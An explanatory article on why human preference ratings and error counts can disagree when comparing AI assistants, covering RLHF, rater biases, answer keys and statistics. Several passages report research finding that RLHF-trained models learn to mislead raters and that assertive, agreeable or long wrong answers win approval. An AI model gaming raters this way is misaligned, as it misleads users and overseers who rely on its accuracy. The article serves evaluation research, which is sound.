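# When human preference ratings and error detection disagree about which assistant is better

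## What preference ratings and error detection each measure

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, writes code, summarizes documents and checks other people's work. Developers and researchers usually compare two assistants either by asking people which outputs they prefer or by counting errors. These methods can rank the assistants in opposite orders, and then whoever is choosing or training an assistant has to decide which result to act on.

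An invented example shows how preference ratings and error detection can disagree. A web shop runs a program every night to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The programmer wrote the date comparison backwards, so the program deletes the active accounts and keeps the unused ones. Two assistants review the program. In Review A, the first assistant compliments the tidy layout, suggests a clearer name for one variable, explains the suggestion in two well-written paragraphs and concludes that the program is ready to run. In Review B, the second assistant writes two lines, noting that the comparison on line 14 is backwards and will delete active customers, and that line 20 has a stray space.

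A rater with forty such pairs to judge may well pick Review A, because it reads like the work of a careful colleague, while Review B is curt and spends half its length on a space. A researcher who scores the reviews against an answer key, a list of the errors actually in the program, gets the opposite result. The only error on the list is the comparison on line 14, which Review B found and Review A missed.

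In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI paper on training models to review code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe a choice that even someone who knows the program perfectly could find hard. One review correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two minor quibbles and gets nothing wrong. The researchers ask contractors whether each review identifies a particular known bug, whether it misses anything severe, and whether it includes trivial or imaginary problems. Contractors then rate how good the review is overall, which gives a preference rating separate from the error detection measured by the question about the known bug.

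### Preference ratings and what training does with them

A preference rating is a person's judgement of which output is better, or of how good one output is overall. In a pairwise choice, the rater reads two answers to the same request and picks one. Interfaces vary in how precisely raters can record the strength of their preference. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option, which forces a choice. Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

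Raters can also score a single output on its own. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rate overall quality from 1 to 7. McAleese and colleagues also used a scale from 1 to 7, but a 7 meant the best of the four reviews on the screen, so their ratings ranked the reviews against each other.

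The thumbs up or thumbs down in a chat window comes from ordinary users, who usually have no second answer to compare, and most messages get no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version at Meta that uses a heart button. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, and a message without one counts as a zero, whether the user spotted a mistake or was satisfied and closed the app.

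Raters may well consider correctness in all of these formats, as far as they can judge it, but none of the formats requires them to. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer in a pair is only better than the other, and both may be wrong.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these ratings to train the assistant. The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions and has it write several answers to each of many requests, which raters then compare. Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts this model until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a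 lead of one point means about 73%. So if raters pick polished reviews over blunt ones 73 times in 100, polished reviews end up scoring about one point higher. Finally, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which limits how much the assistant can change to raise its score. Raters don't read the answers at this stage, and whatever they favoured earlier, knowingly or not, becomes more common in what the assistant writes.

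*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and how highly an automatic stand-in for that rater scores it. RLHF training raises the stand-in's score. This improves correctness only to the extent that the score tracks approval and approval tracks correctness.

Reward can also come from sources other than RLHF. Lambert treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a separate stage of training. It suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct and whether users like them as separate considerations in choosing ChatGPT's reward signals.

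### Two senses of error detection

An error-detection score is a count or rate of real errors. A high score is good when the assistant is reviewing a program or writing a critique (a text that points out problems in another output), because the assistant found those errors in the work under review. A high score is bad when the assistant is summarizing a report or telling a patient what to do about a fever, because someone else found the errors in what the assistant wrote.

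| Task | Where the errors are | What the answer key holds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing critiques | In the work under review | The known flaws in that work |
| Reviewing code | In the program under review | The known bugs and their places |
| Writing code | In the assistant's own program | Tests that a correct program passes |
| Summarizing | In the assistant's own summary | What the source does and does not support |
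| Giving medical advice | In the assistant's own advice | What qualified clinicians accept as correct and safe |

Both senses apply to a critique. If an assistant reviewing someone else's work reports a nonexistent bug, it makes an error of its own, called a false alarm. The complaint about the stray space in the invented case is accurate, because the space is there. McAleese and colleagues call a complaint like that a nitpick, and their form has separate questions for nitpicks and fake problems. Whether a nitpick earns credit depends on whether the person who wrote the answer key thought it worth recording.

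Summaries are usually judged on faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary. A faithful summary can still be false if it repeats a mistake in the source, such as the wrong year for an election. Silently correcting the year would make the summary true but unfaithful. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) lists faithfulness and truth separately among ten error types that annotators mark yes or no. The list also includes repetition, bad formatting and refusing a reasonable request, so "error" can cover much more than false statements. Two researchers' error counts for the same summary may differ just because one of them counts refusals.

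### Recall, precision, false alarms and false approvals

Suppose a program has 10 real errors, and an assistant reports 8 problems, of which 6 are real. Suppose also that raters look at 20 wrong outputs and judge 9 of them correct.

- Recall is the share of real errors that the assistant finds: 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.
- Precision is the share of reported errors that are real: 6 ÷ 8 = 75%.
- False alarms are reported problems that do not exist: 8 − 6 = 2.
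- The false approval rate is how often raters judge a wrong output to be correct: 9 ÷ 20 = 45%.

Recall means little without precision. If the program has 200 lines and each of the 10 errors is on its own line, an assistant that flags every line has a recall of 100%. Its precision is 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, so a reader would have to sort through 190 false alarms to find the errors.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, someone checks whether each reported problem is real. Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors the document contains, and for most real documents nobody knows. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which concerns an AI checker for published AI papers, measures recall with planted errors, which are put into a text on purpose so that their locations are known. The researchers made 15 altered papers containing 90 planted errors in total and counted how many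 the checker flagged. For precision, they had people verify a sample of the checker's reports.

The false approval rate is the share of an assistant's wrong outputs that raters approve. It describes the raters' judgement, so a rater who approves everything has a rate of 100% however good the assistant is. Wen and colleagues call it the human false positive rate, which can be confusing because papers on code review use "false positive" for a false alarm, where a reviewer objects to something that is fine.

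### Why the two methods disagree

There are three broad explanations when raters prefer the assistant with the higher error count. More than one can be true at once, but they call for different responses.

Raters may be responding to something real that the error count leaves out. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking it. A warmer reply acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and some rest. Neither contains a factual error, so an error count scores them equally, but most people would prefer one to the other. Counting false statements also favours an assistant that makes few claims, since one that refuses every question never says anything false.

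People disagree about how much weight qualities such as clarity and style deserve against correctness. In *JudgeBench*, a test for AI models that judge other models' answers, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) propose a strict order in which an answer must first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then be judged on style. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, an assistant that replies "1+1=2" has made a true statement but loses to one that replies "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts the question. Between two answers that both attempt it, the correct one wins regardless of style. This order is easy to accept for a mathematics problem, but harder to accept when the error is tiny and the difference in clarity is large. A medical leaflet that gets the year of a drug's approval wrong but makes it plain when to call an ambulance may serve a patient better than a flawless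 page the patient can't follow. When a preference rests on qualities like clarity, it is sensible to report it beside the error count.

Raters may also miss the errors, and experiments confirm that they miss many. In the web shop case, a rater who never traces the date comparison cannot tell whether the bug Review B reports is real, so a preference for Review A is based only on how the two reviews are written. One way to distinguish this from a preference for real qualities is to show the rater the backwards comparison and ask again. A rater who switches to Review B cared about the bug all along but lacked the information. Raters can get that information if they have more time, more expertise, a chance to run the code, or a list of suspected errors to check. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help, because raters can all miss the bug and still agree with each other.

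Finally, the answer key may be faulty, so the error count can be wrong even when the raters are right. Incomplete keys are a particular risk with planted errors. Suppose a researcher plants 5 errors in a program that already had 5 unknown ones. Assistant X reports 4 of the planted errors. Assistant Y reports the same 4, plus 3 of the old errors and 1 that does not exist. Scored against the key, both have a recall of 4 ÷ 5 = 80%, but X has a precision of 100% and Y only 4 ÷ 8 = 50%, so X looks clearly better. Scored against all 10 real errors, Y has a recall of 70% and X has 40%, and Y's precision rises to 7 ÷ 8, or about 88%, so an expert could reasonably prefer Y.

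Researchers handle gaps in the answer key in different ways. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a paper on having language models review work for errors, measures against planted errors only and acknowledges that a correct report of an older defect counts as a false positive. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) takes its key from a reference fix for each program. Because this key covers only the defects that the fix repairs, the paper does not report precision. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts an assistant's review comments into those that match a human reviewer's comment, those that are accurate and reasonable but match nothing, and those that are fabricated. Only the fabricated comments are clearly false alarms, since the accurate but unmatched ones may reflect gaps in the key.

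An answer key can also contain errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore assigns each apparent mistake by a model to one of three sources: the model was wrong, the grading program marked a correct answer wrong because its form was unfamiliar, or the problem or its reference solution was defective. Only the first should count against the model. The remedy for a faulty key is to have experts recheck the disputed items and then rescore both assistants.

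Some items can't be fixed that way. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for bad labels in published tests, describes pairs of answers so close in quality that neither is consistently better. Such pairs can still be useful as preference data for training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test items because the test treats each label as correct.

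## Why people prefer answers that contain errors

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues studied what affects preference ratings by having two separate groups of people judge the same 900 outputs. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other group marked which of the ten error types each output contained.

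The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a statistical model that estimates how many points each type of error takes off the overall score and sets the weakest effects to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the text in the request each lowered it by much less. Four error types had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

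This regression can't show whether raters noticed the factual errors and forgave them, or never noticed them. It also relies on crowdworkers' error marks, which were least consistent for factual errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers reached 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Inconsistent marks make an error type look less influential than it is, so they may explain part of the low weight for factual errors.

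Crowdworkers' overall impression of an output also seems to affect how many errors they mark in it. As a check on attention, the researchers included some outputs that answered a different request. These outputs were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked more factual errors in the misplaced outputs.

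### Assertive answers

For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. Other hidden instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 outputs as before, and the authors annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves, to estimate the true error rates. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of outputs with a factual error:

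| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the authors in every row, and the gap was widest for the assertive outputs. They also ranked the three rows by accuracy in the opposite order, putting the assertive outputs first where the authors put them last.

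The reversed order is less certain than the gap. The 300 examples were spread over five conditions, about 60 each, so the authors' figures for the assertive and uninstructed outputs differ by only two or three outputs. The authors themselves served as the experts, and they concede that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

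A third group rated how assertive each output was, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality (1 would be perfect). It is unclear which causes which. People may like assertive answers, or they may find an answer assertive because they already think it is good. The wording of the question adds to the doubt, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and some of the tasks called for a compelling product description, which needs to be persuasive to be good.

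Stated confidence also affects people who are answering questions themselves. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. Their average confidence rose from 67% to 78% if they saw only the answer, and from 69% to 85% if they also saw how confident the model was. The two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 69% and 70%.

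### The cost of checking

Raters may rely on tone partly because checking facts takes time. Hosking and colleagues paid annotators 60 pence to mark the errors in a pair of outputs and 30 pence to score a pair overall, a median of more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical annotator spent less than three minutes marking the errors in a pair, although the instructions said to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Scoring a pair overall took less than a minute and a half.

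*Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests how much catching errors depends on the effort put into checking, though it tested an AI reviewer and not people. The reviewer checked briefs about company accounts. Some briefs contained a wrong figure, and the reviewer could look up the original accounts one line at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. A human rater faces the same difficulty, since a wrong figure in a well-written brief looks just like a right one until someone opens the accounts.

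People know that chatbots make mistakes, but they check for them inconsistently. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of AI errors. Many respondents said they check. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

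In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was wrong half the time. A browser extension logged the pages that participants visited. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on how much they already trusted chatbots than on the particular answer.

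Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's tone. Participants who got the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", agreed with wrong answers more often than those who had a neutral chatbot. Participants who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. Web search may have done poorly because the researchers picked questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results.

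Some wrong answers are more believable than the right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. Participants agreed with a model's wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time, and they spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to their choice of hard questions and don't expect it to hold in general.

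It is often sensible not to check an answer for errors. Someone who wants an idea for dinner, for example, loses little by skipping the check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked a sample of 50 conversations and found that most concerned recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 responses made factual claims. But 9 of those 12 contained at least one error, usually a plausible one such as a slightly wrong number, and two users picked the option with the most mistakes.

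### Agreement and admitted limits

An answer can also please people by agreeing with them. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied about 5,200 pairs of answers from a public voting site, where users had picked the better answer in each pair. They rated each answer on 29 properties, such as friendliness, clarity and freedom from severe errors, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer wins if it is better on one property and equal on all the others. A result of 50% means the property makes no difference.

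When users had stated an opinion, they favoured support for that opinion over any other property of an answer. When their request contained a mistake or a bias, they paid little attention to whether the answer corrected it. Severe errors did matter to them. Averaged over all kinds of request, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of being preferred, compared with 52.5% for fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for fewer minor ones. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, the figure for severe errors was 76.2%.

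That comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo, because GPT-4-Turbo also supplied the list of errors. Four of the authors checked the list and agreed with 85.1% of it. Where GPT-4-Turbo wrongly listed an error, a user who saw no problem would count in the regression as insensitive to errors.

It is sometimes reasonable to want an answer that supports your opinion. Someone who asks for help arguing that their street needs a cycle lane has no use for an answer that argues against it. The preference does harm when the opinion rests on something false. If the same person believes that cycle lanes are free to build, an answer that agrees will please them, but they will be embarrassed when they repeat the claim at the council meeting.

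Users also disliked answers that admitted limits. Admitting limits was among the three least favoured properties in each of the nine groups of conversations that Li and colleagues selected for their main results, which is consistent with the heavy penalty for refusals that Hosking and colleagues found. Much of this dislike is fair, because an assistant that says it can't help leaves the user without an answer. But when neither of two assistants can answer a question, admitting ignorance is better than making something up, and a rater who doesn't check will probably choose the made-up answer.

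### Length and layout

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for the model that wrote each answer, its position on the screen and a dozen features of the text. Each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, a larger difference than for any other feature. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.14 points lower.

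Participants also tended to see longer answers as more "factual and informative". This survey item combines two qualities, and a longer answer can easily be more informative without being more accurate. The median answer had only 57 words, so the extra length may often have been useful. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that people preferred longer outputs only until the text became repetitive. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so their data can't show whether length led people to overlook errors. The data do show that length influences ratings enough to be worth correcting for, which is the purpose of style control.

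Raters can prefer one assistant overall even when they judge the content of both about equally. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared two sets of notes on short stories about disabled people. The notes identified ableist phrases (wording that treats disabled people as lesser or pitiable), explained the problem and suggested a correction. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote one set. The researchers made the other by merging notes from disabled participants. They used GPT-4o for first drafts, then edited these by hand to match what the participants had written.

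Just over a hundred other disabled people judged both sets of annotations, believing both came from an AI. Judging sentence by sentence, they agreed with each set 72.3% of the time. When asked which annotator they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI, 23.4% chose the human and 32.7% had no preference.

Participants who explained their choice mentioned the AI's consistency and accessible style. Its comments on each story as a whole were bullet points that followed every problem with an alternative, while the human comments were essay-like prose. Participants preferred the AI's notes even though they were less assertive. The AI mostly wrote that a phrase "may reinforce stereotypes", while the human notes were blunter and used terms such as "infantilization".

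There is no answer key for ableist language, and the people who supplied the human notes often disagreed with each other, so the 72.3% measures agreement, not accuracy. So participants may not have chosen the worse annotator. A writer who has to act on the corrections may well find a tidy list more useful.

### How stable the ratings are

If length and layout affect ratings this much, a developer might ask people directly what they care about. The participants in the data that Chen and colleagues analysed had answered that question before they rated any responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave "factual and informative" responses an average importance of 88.7, just behind helpfulness at 89.6.

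Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting numbers and capitalized words as a rough sign of factual content. With these measures, stated priorities had no detectable link to ratings on average. When they instead measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer, the link was clear. So people who say they value accuracy do reward models that seem accurate to others, but those models may not be accurate, especially since longer answers seem more factual.

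Specific requests were a better guide than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Individual tastes were otherwise hard to measure. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, and the two sets of weights had a correlation of only about 0.02. Their simulations gave similarly low figures even when each simulated person had stable tastes, because a median of six conversations per person is too few to reveal them.

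*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters recognize their own choice moments after making it. The method comes from psychology research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped. Fifty raters each picked the answer they preferred from 20 pairs and explained half of their choices in writing. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. Raters failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

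One rater chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised that answer as "specific and accurate".

The experiment tests memory and willingness to object more than the original choice. Raters saw one answer with nothing to compare it to, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps. A rater can choose well and then forget which answer they chose. But if raters can write fluent reasons for a choice they never made, a developer can't learn much from the reasons raters give.

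Wu's raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when chance agreement would be 50%. If many of the pairs were close in quality, we should expect some disagreement. Collecting more ratings averages out this kind of noise, but it doesn't remove a preference for long answers that most raters share.

### How much better raters can do

Better conditions improve raters' judgement modestly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini and compared their verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. The crowdworkers could search the web, and checking facts was their whole task, but a single rater's accuracy was still only 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6%.

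In a later round with the same pool of crowdworkers, single raters reached 82.7%. Their added practice probably explains the improvement, although the more careful raters may also have been more likely to return. An AI fact-checker that the researchers built scored 87.7% on the same sentences.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether this fact-checker could help raters on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, while those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were not significantly more accurate than those without help, because they did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. Among the practised raters in the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence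 lowered accuracy.

There is less evidence on expertise. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes an expert on Italian comics who kept testing the model until it made something up. Few people could have caught that error, and the same user might do no better than anyone else on a question about tax.

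Finding more errors changes a preference rating only if raters take those errors into account. Hosking and colleagues have some evidence that they do. The people who marked errors in their study also gave each output an overall score, and those scores reflected the errors more closely than scores from people who had never seen the list of error types. A developer could therefore get preference ratings that reflect errors better by asking raters about errors first. At the rates Hosking and colleagues paid, this would double the price of each pair from 30 pence to 60.

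## How to measure the disagreement

To show that raters and an error count disagree about two assistants, a researcher has to apply both methods to the same items. Otherwise the rankings may differ only because the questions did. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models that AI agents had trained. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth in a blind vote where people asked their own questions or drew them from a bank. Most voters probably weren't asking about competition mathematics, so the result doesn't show that they ignored correctness.

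The researcher finalizes the answer key before anyone knows which assistant raters prefer. Someone who already knows the winner can easily argue that a disputed bug does or doesn't count.

### Building the answer key

The errors in an answer key can come from four sources, and each has its own bias.

| Source | Advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The researcher knows how many there are and where | They may be easier or harder to find than real errors |
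| Errors someone already caught | They are real, and they mattered to someone | The list leaves out whatever people tend to miss |
| Benchmark answers | They are cheap and don't depend on writing style | Some of the answers or tests are wrong |
| Unhurried expert reading | It works where no test exists | It is slow, and experts disagree |

Planted errors make recall easy to measure, but assistants may find them more easily than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve AI models to judge whether chip designs matched their specifications. For 42 of the designs, one version had a real bug left by the AI model that wrote it, and another had a bug planted by changing a single operation. In 504 verdicts on each kind, the models missed the real bug 28 times and the planted one 9 times. The real bugs may have been harder to spot because they sat in code that a model had generated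 to look right, while each planted bug changed one visible symbol.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a much steeper drop for AI code reviewers. Their F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.847 on planted bugs to 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs had a median length of five lines and followed familiar patterns. Mahmud's result is better evidence about the effect of planting bugs, because the design stays the same and only the bug changes.

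Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs that an AI reviewer tended to miss, and McAleese and colleagues found that these bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than those raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers.

Bugs that people have already found in real software occurred naturally, but an answer key made from them is incomplete. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. At most 8.1% of the bugs that AI agents reported were on that list, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the unlisted reports as real bugs. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the reports that both could settle.

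Paina and colleagues estimate that even an agent that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%, because most of those fixes had not yet been made. The agents also reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed the program's failure to handle certain inputs. So recall measured against maintainers' fixes partly reflects how closely the kinds of bugs an assistant notices match the kinds maintainers notice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reduces this bias by including bugs that the original reviewers missed, though it can include only those that someone eventually noticed.

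Benchmark checks, such as tests that a correct program passes, don't measure how well an answer reads. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) use them for this reason in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and keep them separate from preference labels. They draw 32 answers to each question from the same model and use the benchmark's checks to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the errors are the model's own rather than planted.

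The checks can be wrong, however. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in a coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also reviewed the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and found about 30% of its tasks flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

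A few bad items can distort the result if they all bias it in the same direction. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models appeared to miss. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found errors copied unchanged from older benchmarks into newer ones, so two benchmarks may agree because they share a mistake.

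There may be no test to run on medical advice or a long summary, so experts have to read the outputs without a deadline. Wen and colleagues used a question-answering dataset whose answer key came from three to five readers with no time limit, while the raters in their experiment had three minutes. The extra time makes such a key useful because its readers can find errors that a hurried rater misses.

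Careful readers still disagree. Paina and colleagues checked 100 entries in their own key by hand and rejected 12 of them. An AI agent had rejected 17 of the same 100, and only 6 entries were on both lists. It makes sense to have two experts read each item separately and a third settle any differences.

A researcher with enough resources should combine sources of errors, for example by planting most of them and adding a smaller set of real ones, and then report results for the two sets separately. If the same assistant leads on both, the planting is unlikely to explain its lead. The key also needs items with no known errors, to measure false alarms. An expert should read these too, in case they contain undiscovered errors.

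### Deciding what counts as a find

An assistant can correctly say that a program has a bug but misidentify the bug. In Mahmud's test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also labelled 41% of the correct designs as buggy, so some of its successes were probably luck. An assistant should get credit only when it identifies the bug listed in the answer key.

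AI judges can do this matching well. Paina and colleagues asked a judge whether fixing the reported bug would also fix the listed bug, and vice versa. On a set where experts had confirmed 67 matches, the judge found 97.6% of them on average, and 98.8% of the matches it reported were correct. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), two AI judges each scored 2,143 reports and agreed on 96.9% of them. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with the same judge in 21. Choosing between judges this way takes little work, but it can't reveal mistakes that both make.

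### Collecting blind preferences

Next, people compare the two assistants' outputs on the same items. They shouldn't know which assistant wrote which output, and each assistant should appear on the left equally often. Where a site randomizes the sides, position may have little effect on people's choices. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site for comparing chatbots, and found that the answer in the first position won 49.94% of them.

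One group of raters should choose the output they prefer, and a different group should mark errors. Hosking and colleagues found that marking errors brings people's overall scores closer to the error count, so using one group for both would hide part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues let each rater see a question only once, because someone who has already worked through a problem may judge a second answer to it more accurately.

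To catch careless voting, Huang and colleagues mixed in pairs where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. They also discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. After all the filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes remained. Filtering makes sense for learning what attentive people prefer, but hasty votes may be informative for predicting which assistant customers will choose, since customers also skim.

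Preference ratings don't show whether raters believe an output is correct, so a study has to ask them separately. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an answer was right, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and paid more for correct judgements. Raters who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. A report should state the time limit and the tools, because raters with an hour would probably approve fewer wrong programs.

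### The formulas

Besides recall, the basic comparison needs three formulas.

- **Elo win probability:** the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are the assistants' Elo ratings.
- **False alarm rate:** clean items with a false alarm ÷ all clean items.
- **False approval rate:** outputs that raters judged correct ÷ all outputs, counting only items that both assistants got wrong.

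Elo ratings come from chess. Two assistants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated one odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one point on the reward model's scale equal to about 174 Elo points. On sites such as *Chatbot Arena* (2024), users vote between two anonymous answers, and the ratings of many assistants are fitted at once to all the votes. McAleese and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, while Zilinskas and colleagues leave ties out.

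The restriction of the false approval rate to questions that both assistants got wrong comes from Wen and colleagues. If one assistant fails only on very hard questions and the other fails on easy ones too, raters will catch the second assistant's mistakes more often just because the questions are easier. The restriction removes most of that difference.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A software company has 200 short programs. It planted one bug in each of 120, and experts found no bugs in the other 80. Assistants A and B review every program, and for each program one rater picks the better review.

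| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found (of 120) | 54 (45%) | 84 (70%) |
| Clean programs with a false alarm (of 80) | 8 (10%) | 24 (30%) |
| Reviews preferred (of 200) | 116 (58%) | 84 (42%) |

Raters prefer A, although B finds far more bugs. Both results could be luck, so the company checks each one.

For a share of 58% from 200 votes, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far each way, from 51% to 65%. So the raters' preference for A is probably real, but it could be tiny. In Elo terms, 58% is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42), or 56 points. The interval calculation assumes the votes are independent. If ten people cast 20 votes each, and two of them strongly like A's style, the true interval is wider.

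For the bugs, the company can use the fact that both assistants reviewed the same programs:

| | B finds the bug | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds the bug** | 46 | 8 |
| **A misses it** | 38 | 28 |

Only the programs where one assistant found the bug and the other missed it help compare the two. B alone found the bug in 38 programs, and A alone found it in 8. If the assistants were equally good, those 46 programs should split roughly 23 to 23. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, as (38 − 8)² / (38 + 8) = 19.6. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and a value of at least 19.6 about one time in 100,000, so B is clearly better at finding these bugs.

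The false approval rate uses the 28 programs where both assistants missed the bug. Suppose raters judge 21 of A's 28 reviews correct and 14 of B's 28. The rates are then 75% and 50%, which suggests that A is more convincing when it is wrong, although 28 programs are too few to be sure.

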